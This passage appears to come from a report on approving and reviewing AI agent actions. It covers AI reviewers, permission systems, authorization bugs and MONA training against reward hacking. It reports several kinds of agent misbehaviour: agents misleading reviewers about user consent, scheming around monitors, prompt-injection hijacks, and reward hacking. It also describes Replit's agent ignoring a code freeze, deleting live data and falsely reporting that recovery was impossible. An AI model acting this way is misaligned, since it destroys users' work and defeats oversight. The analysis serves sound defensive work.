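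Still, the 39 per cent is good evidence that people make real choices about plans. The user sees a plan once, in language she understands, when changing course is still easy, and she can reject the whole approach. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, and recommend that permission systems distinguish refusing one action from refusing the whole approach. If the programmer refuses a command that deletes the large photographs, the agent may reasonably look for another way to delete them, when she meant it to keep them.

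Salerno and colleagues also warn software designers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the approvals may only reflect *approval fatigue*, the tendency to stop paying attention after many prompts. Many products offer a "don't ask again" button, which tired users press. By June 2026, 62 per cent of Claude Code users had at least once pressed it for shell commands (instructions typed to the operating system) or used the mode that skips permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions began in that mode.

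*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar habits at OpenAI, where a sizeable minority of staff allowed every command beginning with "python", which is enough to run almost any program. Making an agent ask about everything may therefore lead to less oversight than having it ask rarely.

### A test with planted commands

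To measure attention directly, someone has to plant dangerous requests among the real ones, as the furniture maker's auditor did with forged invoices. Anthropic did this with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research company. They worked with Claude Code in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. In each session, the software replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The dangerous command did not run, even if the tester approved it.

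The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6 per cent. Anthropic's AI reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. The testers stopped about 17 per cent of commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the AI reviewer's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the decline, although testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been quicker or less careful from the start.

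Anthropic was testing its own product, and the test conditions may have made the figure for humans too low. The testers had no projects of their own to lose, and a programmer is likely to look harder at a command that could delete her own work. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. The commands were chosen to be clearly dangerous, which should have made them easier for both the human and AI reviewers to catch.

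A calculation from Anthropic's figures shows that having a person check whatever the AI reviewer allowed would have helped little. The AI missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers stopped six of those. Together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6 per cent, compared with 937 for the AI alone. If their errors had been independent, the testers would have stopped about 16 of the 116. As with two radiologists who look at the same AI marks, the second check was weaker on the cases the first had missed.

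Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the AI reviewer. Users chose their own mode, and Anthropic recommends personal review for high-stakes work, so the manual sessions may have contained more of that work.

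People did much better in an experiment outside the company. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people who do not work in software to supervise a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who were asked to approve or block each action blocked about 60 per cent of the unrequested actions and about 6 per cent of those the task required.

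Yan's participants saw each action described in plain language, including the amount of money or the recipient, and they made only 18 decisions. More than a third of the actions deserved a refusal, so participants had reason to stay alert. Anthropic's testers saw one bad command among many technical ones. The two results are compatible, and suggest that how often a person catches a bad action depends heavily on how many requests she gets and how clearly each one describes what will happen.

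### Anthropic's auto mode

Anthropic calls its arrangement *auto mode*. In Claude Code's manual mode, as Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains, only reading files goes ahead without a question. In auto mode, which is now the default for people working with Claude Code interactively, an action passes through several steps:

1. Claude Code checks the user's own rules, which may forbid an action, allow it or require a question to the user. Auto mode ignores very broad permissions, such as one for every Python program.
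2. Most reading of files and editing inside the project folder goes ahead without review. The user can inspect the edits later and undo them.
3. Nearly everything else, including most shell commands and network requests, goes to the reviewer, which Anthropic calls a classifier.
4. The classifier first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, it considers the same material again, this time reasoning before it decides.
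5. If it blocks the action, the agent receives a reason and looks for a safer way to continue.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the quick check and the slower one as originally designed. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of the commands. According to Anthropic's current documentation, it also receives the project's standing instructions.

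The classifier interprets the user's authorisation narrowly. "Clean up my branches" does not authorise the agent to delete a batch of branches (parallel versions of the code). To lift a block, the user has to name both the action and whatever makes it dangerous, such as the exact folder to delete. She can also say "don't publish anything yet", and the classifier will enforce it. But it rereads such instructions from the conversation each time, and the software may drop them when it shortens a long conversation, so a written rule is safer.

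After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the user goes back to approving actions. If no user was present, the original design ended the run. The current version refuses the action and lets the agent continue with other work.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex relies more on a *sandbox*, a restricted environment where the agent can read files, edit a designated folder and run local commands, normally without internet access. OpenAI's reviewer, Auto-review, judges only requests to act outside the sandbox.

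Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and go ahead without review. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval. Auto-review approves 713 and denies seven. After four of the denials, the agent finds a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stops and asks the user, who therefore answers three questions instead of 720.

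The sandbox is the main safeguard, since about 93 per cent of the actions never reach the reviewer. This is reasonable if the sandbox contains nothing valuable, but the folder the agent may edit can contain the programmer's unsaved work from that morning, and Auto-review will not check an edit that overwrites it.

For each request, the reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, the relevant commands and their results, and the proposed action. OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, says the reviewer does not see the agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can look up missing facts but rarely does. After a denial, the agent must find a genuinely safer alternative or stop and ask, and it may not pursue the same result through a workaround. Three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, interrupt the agent's turn.

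The user can overrule a denial, but only for one retry of that exact action. The retry goes back to the AI reviewer, which considers her approval but can still refuse if its policy does not let users override that kind of denial. In that case she can only recommend the action, and the AI decides whether to approve it, at least until she switches to another mode.

### Why the reviewer is separate from the agent

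OpenAI objects to having an agent judge the safety of its own commands because its training rewards completing tasks, which puts pressure on it to treat approval as an obstacle. A separate reviewer has a narrower job, and its decisions are easier to test and improve. The argument resembles Fama and Jensen's case for separating ratification from initiation, except that the conflict comes from training rather than salaries.

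Anthropic's main concern is that an agent could persuade its reviewer to approve a harmful command. For example, an agent about to delete files may write that the user approved the deletion earlier or that it created the files itself, and a reviewer that reads this may accept it as true. The classifier therefore judges the command and the user's messages without seeing the agent's explanations. Leaving out tool results also protects the classifier from instructions in web pages or files.

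This protection also withholds information that the classifier may need. If the programmer says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job 4127, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked up the number or guessed it. Auto-review has access to the lookup, but this also exposes it to whatever else the results contain.

Anthropic found that the classifier was worse at recognising actions that went too far when it also read the agent's messages and the results. A version that read only the commands missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked things that users had plainly requested. The classifier needs information about what the user wanted, and Anthropic concluded that this should come from the user.

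### What the rates mean for 100,000 commands

Suppose agents at a large company submit 100,000 commands for review and 100 of them are dangerous. These numbers are hypothetical. With *D* dangerous and *H* harmless commands, a catch rate *c* and a false-block rate *f*, a reviewer

- stops *c* · *D* dangerous commands and lets (1 − *c*) · *D* through;
- blocks *f* · *H* harmless ones.

| Reviewer | Dangerous commands stopped | Dangerous commands let through | Harmless commands blocked |
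|---|---|---|---|
| People, 13.6% catch rate | 14 | 86 | Not measured |
| AI reviewer, 89% catch rate, 0.4% false-block rate | 89 | 11 | 400 |
| AI reviewer, 83% catch rate, 0.4% false-block rate | 83 | 17 | 400 |
| Anthropic's quick check alone, 93.4% catch rate, 8.5% false-block rate | 93 | 7 | 8,500 |

These rates come from different tests. The 13.6 and 89 per cent catch rates come from the planted commands. The false-block rates come from 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees and were measured with an earlier version of the classifier. The other two catch rates come from 52 real actions in which an agent had overreached. No single test has shown that one reviewer achieves both 89 and 0.4 per cent, so the second row is only an illustration.

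Even in that row, only 89 of the 489 commands the reviewer blocks are dangerous, or 18 per cent. If 10 commands in 100,000 were dangerous instead of 100, the share would fall to about 2 per cent. The agent can usually recover from a wrong block with one more attempt, whereas a wrong approval may destroy a customer database. Checking all 100,000 commands by hand at five seconds each would take about 139 hours and, at the testers' rate, would stop 14 of the 100 dangerous ones.

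The last two rows show that the slower second check keeps about 8,100 harmless commands from being blocked but lets ten additional dangerous ones through. A company whose agents can reach its customer database might prefer the stricter setting, without the second check, for commands that involve the database and the looser one for everything else.

### The harder cases

The classifier missed 17 per cent of the 52 real actions, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. These actions still deserve more attention than their small number suggests, because they were mistakes that agents had really made, whereas researchers had picked the planted commands to be clearly dangerous.

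In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to shared code), the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the change's history. The user has an advantage here because she knows what she meant. Anthropic therefore writes that auto mode may be a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, but describes it as an improvement for people who would otherwise turn the prompts off.

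OpenAI's published rates have similar weaknesses. Auto-review stopped 90.3 per cent of overreaching actions in a test with artificial cases. On real requests from OpenAI's staff, it approved 99.1 per cent of those that users had approved. The second figure is based on the assumption that the users were right to approve, which is doubtful if they approve nearly everything.

Anthropic also paid for outside tests. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode with artificial attacks. The classifier missed 12 per cent of them at first and 7 per cent after Anthropic made improvements. In a test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack the agent with planted instructions succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 per cent succeeded against an OpenAI model with Auto-review. This is weak evidence of how well the two reviewers work, because only 0.09 per cent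 of attempts succeeded against recent Claude models without any reviewer. Most of the resistance evidently came from the models themselves. OpenAI had updated Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the result.

An AI reviewer that reads only a command can miss what the command will actually do, just as a human reviewer can. Wu, Chen and colleagues propose running each command first in a sealed copy of the project. A reviewer then receives a short report of what the command did, such as "deleted the source folder", and either keeps the result or restores the earlier state. In a test with 102 tasks where the danger was hidden inside an innocent-looking tool, harm occurred in 7.8 per cent of tasks with this method and in at least 35.3 per cent with six existing systems. The method blocked only 1 per cent of matching harmless tasks.

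One of the six was auto mode, but with an OpenAI model as its classifier, so the test does not measure Anthropic's product. The method also works only for actions that the software can reverse, such as deleting a folder. The software cannot recall a sent email, so the sealed copy has no internet access. Wu, Chen and colleagues designed the report for an AI reviewer, but a person would probably benefit from it too.

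### When the question returns to a person

Both companies treat the user as the last resort, and Yan's experiment gives a reason to be cautious about that. In one group, a model screened the simulated assistant's actions and asked participants only about doubtful ones. It asked about all seven actions that went too far, but participants approved 46 per cent of them. This group blocked slightly less overreach than the group asked to approve every action.

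A third group set general rules beforehand for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When asked, they approved two-thirds of the actions that went too far. Overall, this group blocked only about 40 per cent of such actions. Yan points out that "ask" looks cautious but only postpones the decision. A programmer who never wants the agent to touch the customer database should therefore choose "never", assuming the software enforces the rule.

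A user who gets three questions a day instead of 720 has more time for each but may assume the AI has already caught anything dangerous. The prompt could counter this by showing why the reviewer refused and what the command would destroy. Neither company has published a catch rate for people who answer only these returned questions, though planted commands would measure it just as well.

Both companies describe cases where their AI reviewers should not be the only protection. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Trębacz and colleagues write that Auto-review does not guarantee security and that testers had misled it into approving actions wrongly. They also exclude *scheming*, in which a model strategically hides its aims, from the threats Auto-review is meant to cover. A scheming agent could make a harmful request look ordinary, or do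 damage inside the sandbox, where nobody reviews its actions. OpenAI wants other methods to address scheming, including monitoring the agent's reasoning.

### Who is responsible in a team of agents

An agent can also delegate work to other agents, which makes consent harder to trace. If the main agent tells a helper to delete the old photographs, the helper receives the instruction as if it came from the user. A reviewer that watched only the helper would conclude that the user had authorised the deletion. Claude Code therefore checks the task when the main agent hands it over, then each of the helper's actions, and finally the helper's report. If the classifier flags the report, the main agent still receives it with a warning, so the classifier is only a recommender at that stage.

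Some harm does not come from any single command. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had agents build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. The two goals were incompatible, so the agents had to choose between them. A reviewer checking each command would find nothing to block, because writing a program that misses patients looks the same as writing one that does not.

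Either a single agent did the whole job, or a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents, all running on the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and small with the remaining two.

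Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams tested the complete program less often than single agents did, and they less often tried to fix it when they noticed that it would harm patients. Single agents scored an average of 24 points higher than teams, but the gap shrank to 4 points once the analysis accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and attempted a repair.

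Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every agent that it was personally responsible did not reliably help either. Naming one programmer agent as safety lead worked better, though results varied across models. This agent had to make sure the complete program was safe, and it could change any file, including other agents' files. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a document in which the manager agent set out the safety requirements before dividing the work.

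Unlike a "critic" that can only point out problems, the lead has the authority to repair them. The study does not test the effect of this authority alone, because the lead received it together with the responsibility. The results also varied by task. When the agents built a news recommender instead, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and diffusion of responsibility explained less of the difference.

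All the models came from Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work. The standard of comparison was a single agent's choices, which were not necessarily right. The safety lead ran on the same model as the rest of its team, so it could make sure that somebody tested the complete program but might still overlook a danger that this model tends to miss.

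## Agent software: whether an approval or a refusal takes effect

A finance manager can judge a payment request correctly and still not get the result she chose. The software may lose her approval, carry out a payment she refused, or use an approval after the facts behind it have changed. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for such failures in AI models, the frameworks that run them and published workflows.

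### Two duties

Deng and colleagues require two things of agent software. After a refusal, the software must not carry out the action, even if it reverses it later. It must also complete approved work within a set limit, provided that the work is still possible, the approval still stands and its conditions still hold.

The work the software still owes at any moment is

*pending* = *A* \ *C*,

which means every action in *A*, the set that the latest decision approves, except those in *C*, the set already completed. Suppose the manager approves payments for timber and glue and refuses one for varnish. Once the agent has paid for the timber, only the glue is pending. If she then withdraws her approval for the glue, nothing is. The software must store the refusal separately, because an empty list of pending work does not tell it which payments are forbidden.

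A program can pass a test of refusals alone by doing nothing. As a baseline, Deng and colleagues included a program that never acts. It carried out none of the 100 refused actions and none of the 100 approved ones.

### Approvals that get lost

The researchers first gave three models 100 customer-service tasks each, such as cancelling an order or changing an address. They ran each task once with an approval and once with a refusal, then checked the shop's database to see whether the action had been carried out. The models completed 293 of the 300 approved tasks and none of the 300 refused ones.

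In five of the seven failures, the model asked again about something the user had already approved. One of these questions may have been justified, because the model had found a price difference. In the other two failures, a model confused two addresses or lost track of an approved exchange later in the conversation. Restating exactly what the user had approved raised one model's completions from 142 to 150 out of 150, but all of the improvement came from three tasks, and the other two models showed no clear benefit.

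Much larger losses occurred in the *framework*, the software that passes a model's requests to tools, pauses for approval and then resumes. The CrewAI framework failed to carry out 336 of 672 approved actions after a pause. These workflows had parallel branches or a step that chose the next branch. CrewAI saved the approval and the business data, but when it resumed, it had no record that it still needed to return to the approved branch.

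When Deng and colleagues repaired this bookkeeping, all 672 actions went through. The tests reused 42 tasks in many variations, so a typical company should not expect the same 50 per cent loss rate. A company whose workflow triggers the fault might lose the same approval every time. CrewAI obeyed all 672 refusals, so a test that checked only refusals would not have revealed the fault.

Google's Agent Development Kit lost approvals for a different reason. The model asked to cancel two orders in parallel, and the user approved both. If the two approvals came back in one reply, the framework cancelled only one order. This happened in all three tasks with all three models, but never when the approvals came back separately. A framework therefore has to keep track of each request a person has approved.

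### When "Reject" changes nothing

Deng and colleagues also examined published workflows for n8n, a tool that links apps into automated sequences. They could compare what happened after "Approve" and "Reject" in 59 workflows, four of which carried out the action after the person pressed "Reject".

Three of the four workflows waited for an answer but never checked what it was. One sent a reply to a customer, one ordered a video and one published a social media post. The fourth followed its rejection branch, but that branch wrote "Approved" in the status field. Changing that word to "Pending" fixed it. All four passed a check that only looked for an approval step. Deng and colleagues had selected workflows whose approval paths were easy to interpret, so 4 in 59 is not an estimate for n8n as a whole.

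A refusal can also arrive too late. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) found that in all five tested frameworks that ask for approval before an action, a parallel action could go through while another was waiting for approval.

### An approval that has gone stale

Suppose the furniture maker has €100,000 in the bank. The manager approves the €48,000 timber payment on condition that at least €40,000 remains afterwards. The payment would leave €52,000. Before the agent sends it, the company pays €20,000 in wages, which she has also approved. The timber payment would now leave only €32,000, so her approval no longer covers it. If the software stored the approval without the condition, it pays anyway, and the company falls below her minimum even though both of her approvals were sensible.

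Deng and colleagues tested approvals using simulated bank accounts in the Agno framework. A user approved a transfer on condition that a reserve remained, and another authorised payment then reduced the balance. The transfer still ran in all four such cases with each of the three models. Agno also carried out transfers after the user had withdrawn approval. It stored the earlier confirmation separately from the conversation and acted on it before processing the message that withdrew it.

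To prevent this, an approval must contain three things. It must name the *exact action*, including the payee, account and amount, or a forger who changes the account can use an approval meant for the real supplier. It must state the *conditions*, such as the €40,000 reserve, because the software can recheck only the conditions it is given. It must have an *expiry*, because nobody can list every fact that might change. If the approval lapses at five o'clock, the software cannot use it to pay the invoice three weeks later, after someone has settled it by cheque.

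European payment rules already require part of this. *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, a chapter of an EU regulation, requires the code that confirms an online payment to be specific to the amount and payee, and to become invalid if either changes. But the code would not protect the manager's reserve, because neither the amount nor the payee changed.

Real products have had both kinds of fault. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories for faults, all since fixed, in three agent products. In twelve, the product did something the approval did not cover, such as running a command with arguments that the prompt had not displayed. In the other five, the approval remained in effect after a relevant change. For example, a product ran a script that the user had approved, even though someone had since rewritten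 it. Thirteen of the advisories concern a single product, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem is.

### Permission for one exact action

Several papers from 2026 propose similar remedies. Applied to the timber invoice, the procedure would be:

1. The manager approves €48,000 to Holm Timber's known account for this invoice, if €40,000 remains, until five o'clock today.
2. An approval service issues a permit with these terms and a unique number. The agent can carry the permit but cannot create or alter one.
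3. The agent submits the payment with the permit.
4. The payment software compares the two and checks again that the reserve is sufficient and that the permit is unused, unexpired and not withdrawn. It then marks the permit as used and makes the payment, all in one indivisible step.

The check and the payment have to be a single, indivisible last step, because otherwise the wages could leave the account between the two. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, systems that rechecked approval just before acting still let through actions that someone had withdrawn approval for after the recheck.

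The checks must also all apply to the same approval. Suppose the manager approved version 1 of an invoice on Monday and version 2 on Tuesday, then withdrew Tuesday's approval. If the software checks separately whether any approval is still valid and whether any approval matches the current version, both checks pass, although no valid approval covers version 2.

Refusing a payment stops it only if the agent has no other way to pay. In *Guarded Commits*, Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) therefore propose giving the necessary password or key only to the component that checks the approval. They note that coding agents often run with access to the user's own credentials, which an agent could use to bypass the check.

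Limiting a permit to one use matters most when something goes wrong. In an example from *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a payment request arrives but the reply gets lost, so an agent that tries again may pay twice. *LEANGUARD* (2026) addresses this by recording the request before the tool runs, and *Agenra* (2026) treats a permit as used even if the tool fails. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) adds that the record of used permits must survive a crash and prevent the system from issuing a second permit for the same approval. In a small demonstration in *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 32 simultaneous attempts to use one permit produced exactly one action in each of 100 trials.

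The best evidence for the remedy as a whole comes from Santos-Grueiro, who added such a check to LangChain, a popular framework. In one test set, the facts or the approval changed after the person had approved but before the action ran. Without the check, LangChain carried out all 28 actions whose approval was no longer valid. With the check, it carried out none of them. In a broader test, the check let through all 62 actions that had a valid approval and refused the other 69. In separate timing tests, it added less than a millisecond on average to an operation of about 50 milliseconds. Because the researcher scripted the changes, the tests don't measure how often companies would need the check.

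Even with an exact permit, an action can have unapproved effects. Zhang and colleagues describe an approved change to an invoice that also triggers a notification nobody approved. Their system holds back database changes, compares them with what the person approved and cancels them if they differ. On 206 business tasks, it let every correct change through and stopped every incorrect one they tested.

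Stricter permits make the second duty harder to fulfil. Santos-Grueiro's check refused several harmless actions because someone had changed a field that the agent had never read. If the timber payment fails for a technical reason, the manager has to approve it again, perhaps after the discount has expired. Somebody has to choose which facts matter, because checking too few lets stale approvals through and checking too many blocks useful work.

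A permit also covers only one action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) warns that actions a user would permit individually can together achieve something she has forbidden. For example, a user who has forbidden publishing the customer list might let an agent copy it to a shared folder, and later let the agent make that folder public.

### An instruction is not an enforced refusal

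In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an app with an AI agent from the coding platform Replit. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing was to change. According to SaaStr's account, the agent kept changing code despite repeated instructions, including eleven warnings in capital letters. It then deleted the live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

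The freeze existed only as text in a conversation. According to SaaStr, Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze, and the agent could change the database, which held both test and live data. The agent also wrote that recovery was impossible, but Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin restored the data himself.

Fortune also quotes the agent's explanation that it had "panicked". This is weak evidence of the cause, since the same agent was wrong about the recovery. Replit's chief executive promised a refund and an investigation, according to NDTV.

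Replit soon began to separate the two databases. According to its current documentation, the agent cannot modify the live database and reads it through a read-only copy. When the user publishes a new version of the app, changes to the database's structure take effect only after she approves them, and the software flags those that could remove data. An agent that disregards an instruction can therefore no longer delete the live data by itself. The user can still approve a harmful change, but she can test it on a copy first.

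Deng and colleagues' test of 300 refusals suggests that models have become better at obeying them. But with only 100 refusals per model, the test cannot rule out that a model fails to obey up to 3.7 per cent of them, which would be far too high a rate for an agent with access to a company's only customer database.

A model can also break a rule because it does not know that the facts have changed. Santos-Grueiro instructed five models to act only while their approval and its conditions held, then changed the approval or a condition during the task. Without a notice of the change, Claude Sonnet 5.5 carried out an unauthorised action in 30 of 36 runs. With a notice it did so in none, but a weaker model, Gemma 4, still did so in 10. When Sonnet received no notice but could look up the status, it checked after the change in only 12 of 36 runs and acted without authority in 22. A check in the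 software that carries out the action works even if the model does not look up the status.

### What the log must record

Suppose the €48,000 has gone to a thief, and the log records "payment approved by finance manager, payment made". This entry doesn't show whether the manager carelessly approved the forged account or approved the correct one, which the agent then replaced. Bindschaedler and colleagues make the same complaint about a log entry containing only "Alice approved", because it doesn't identify what she approved.

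An auditor needs five records to tell these cases apart:

- the request and evidence exactly as the approver saw them;
- the decision, with the approver's name, the time, the exact action, its conditions and expiry, and the version of the company's rules then in force;
- the command that the model issued;
- what the framework ran and when, with the state of each condition at that moment;
- what actually changed, according to the bank or database rather than the agent.

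In *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) propose also recording who started the task, whose authority the agent used and what data it accessed.

The auditor then follows the payment from the request to the bank and looks for the first point at which two records disagree:

| First disagreement | Where the fault lies | Example |
|---|---|---|
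| The facts and the approver's screen | The request | The summary left out the new bank account |
| The approver's screen and her decision | The approval | She saw an unexplained new account and approved it |
| Her decision and the model's command | The model | The agent asked again instead of paying |
| The command and what ran | The framework | An approved cancellation disappeared during a pause |
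| Her decision and the branch that ran | The workflow | A post appeared after she pressed "Reject" |
| The conditions at approval and at execution | The missing recheck | The wages had used up the reserve |
| The command that ran and the resulting change | A side effect | The database also sent a notification |

The rows for the model, framework and workflow follow a procedure by Deng and colleagues. It located all 120 faults they planted in artificial records, but real records will be messier and can contain several faults at once.

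Even complete records can show only that the new account number was on the screen, not that the manager read it. Bindschaedler and colleagues concede that replaying a decision cannot recover evidence the approver saw elsewhere. For example, if the manager telephoned the supplier before approving, the auditor will know only if she recorded the call.

A log is also of little use if nobody can act on it. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 research papers, manuals and other public documents about agents. Records of what an agent did were clearly visible in 37, but only two clearly described how to recover from a wrong action, and only one how to challenge it. Companies may have procedures they do not publish. Shi and DiFranzo also note that different people need different parts of the record. A supplier whose approved payment never arrived needs the entry for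 that payment and someone with the power to correct it, but not the agent's full log, which may contain other firms' data.

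## Training on approval given before the outcome is known

Permits and logs constrain an agent that already exists. Developers can also influence which actions an agent tends to choose by training it, largely through *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts a task many times, receives a numerical reward for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward.

A trainer can wait for the outcome and reward the agent if the program worked or the payment arrived. Or she can reward each step according to a score that an overseer gives before anyone knows how it turned out. "Approval" here means that score, rather than consent as in earlier sections. The action goes ahead whatever the score, and a low score only makes the agent less likely to take similar steps in future.

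### Reward hacking

A trainer cares about outcomes but can reward them only as she measures them. *Reward hacking* is behaviour that earns a high reward in a way the trainer would not want if she understood it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, gives the example of chatbots that tell users what they want to hear because users rate such answers highly. The problem persists. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted.

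Flattery is a reward hack that takes a single step. A multi-step reward hack needs at least two steps to get the high reward, and no single step is enough. For example, an accounts agent might first loosen a fraud check and later push payments through it. Loosening the check could look like tidying up, and the payments do pass the check, so someone who looks at one step at a time may find nothing wrong.

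Developers usually respond to reward hacking by *patching*, which means changing the reward once they notice the bad behaviour. This fails if nobody notices. It can also make the problem worse, because an agent that hides the behaviour from a monitor avoids the penalty as well as one that stops. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which selects for resistant bacteria.

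### Approval-directed agents and open agencies

The idea of building agents around approval is more than a decade old. Christiano (2014), in *Approval directed agents*, started from the worry that machines as clever as people, pursuing objectives of their own, might shape the future as much as people do. Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, proposed an agent without such an objective. In *Abstract approval-direction* he defines it as one that picks the action *a* with the highest value of

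*V*(*a*) = the extent to which the operator would consider *a* a good action, upon reflection.

He compares this with a goal-directed agent, which maximises a utility function, a formula for how good each outcome is. The furniture maker would struggle to write a formula for "good for the company" that no payment scheme could exploit. Whether the finance manager would approve of one particular transfer is a much smaller question. But the definition depends on what she would approve of "upon reflection", and her view after a week's study may differ from her view at her desk. A trainer can usually collect only the view she has at her desk.

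In *The Open Agency Model*, Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford, objects to the picture of a single agent that has its own goals, makes plans that may be impossible to interpret, and carries them out. In the "open agency" he prefers, some AI systems propose plans, others evaluate them, and people choose among the results. This is close to Fama and Jensen's separation of proposal from ratification, except that software fills most of the roles.

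A reader replying to *The Open Agency Model* points out that a system can drift in a bad direction even if every part of it is well behaved, as companies full of decent people sometimes do. The teams of coding agents that neglected sepsis patients support this point. The reader adds that corporations and regimes, which also have many parts, can be notoriously hard to turn away from their goals. Dividing the work also does not settle how to train the system that proposes the plans. If its reward depends on measured results, it can learn to propose plans that exploit the measure, and the people choosing among the plans may not recognise the ones that do this.

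### Two objectives

Farquhar and colleagues propose a training method for this problem called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). The optimisation is myopic, or short-sighted, because the agent is trained to maximise only the reward for the current step. The approval is non-myopic because the overseer scores each step by how useful she expects it to be later, so the agent's foresight comes from her instead of from trial and error.

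At step *t*, ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to choose the action that maximises

*r*ₜ + expected value of (γ · *r*ₜ₊₁ + γ² · *r*ₜ₊₂ + …),

which is the reward for this step plus the rewards it can expect from all later steps of the task. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, can make later rewards count for less. MONA trains it to maximise

*r*ₜ + *A*ₜ,

where *A*ₜ is the overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Later rewards do not appear in the formula, so they cannot make up for a step that the overseer scores badly.

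Suppose the furniture maker trains its accounts agent on a two-step task. The agent first writes the checks that its payments must pass, then pays a batch of invoices. An overseer scores the checks before the agent pays any invoices. The score for the second step is the share of payments that pass. Thorough checks include a phone call about every changed bank account, so some payments fail, while lax checks only confirm that each invoice has a number.

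| First step | Overseer's score for the checks | Share of payments that pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough checks | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Lax checks | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

Ordinary training (here with γ = 1) compares the totals, so the agent learns to write lax checks. MONA compares only the overseer's scores at the first step, which are 0.9 for thorough checks and 0.7 for lax ones, and the agent learns to write thorough checks.

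Ordinary training rewards the lax checks because they gain 0.4 later and lose only 0.2 in approval. The overseer could prevent this with a heavier penalty, but she would need to know how much later reward they would gain. With MONA, any loss of approval is enough to discourage them. But if she scored the lax checks at 0.95 because they were shorter and easier to read, MONA would teach the agent to write them, which is a single-step reward hack that the method does not address. If she gave both kinds of checks the same score, MONA would not push the agent either way, and the agent would follow its existing habits.

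Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this using diagrams of cause and effect. An agent trained with MONA has an incentive to influence the current state, reward and approval, but not later states or rewards. It therefore still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step.

### Three experiments

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three artificial settings, each with a multi-step hack built in. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in how far ahead they optimised. In the first two settings, the agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, and each task had two steps.

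In the coding task, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A second copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for whether they covered the different cases. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct tests that all had the same answer. For example, if the problem is to decide whether a triangle has two equal sides, and all ten tests use triangles that do, a program can pass by always answering "true". Over ten training runs, models with ordinary training earned more of the measured reward than models trained with MONA, but their programs did worse on high-quality tests the researchers had held back. The MONA models also tried the trick during training, but they did not learn to rely on it.

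The prompt used in this experiment limits what we can learn from it about real training. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer writing incorrect solutions, which left room for training to improve it. They think this subtly affected what the model tried and learned.

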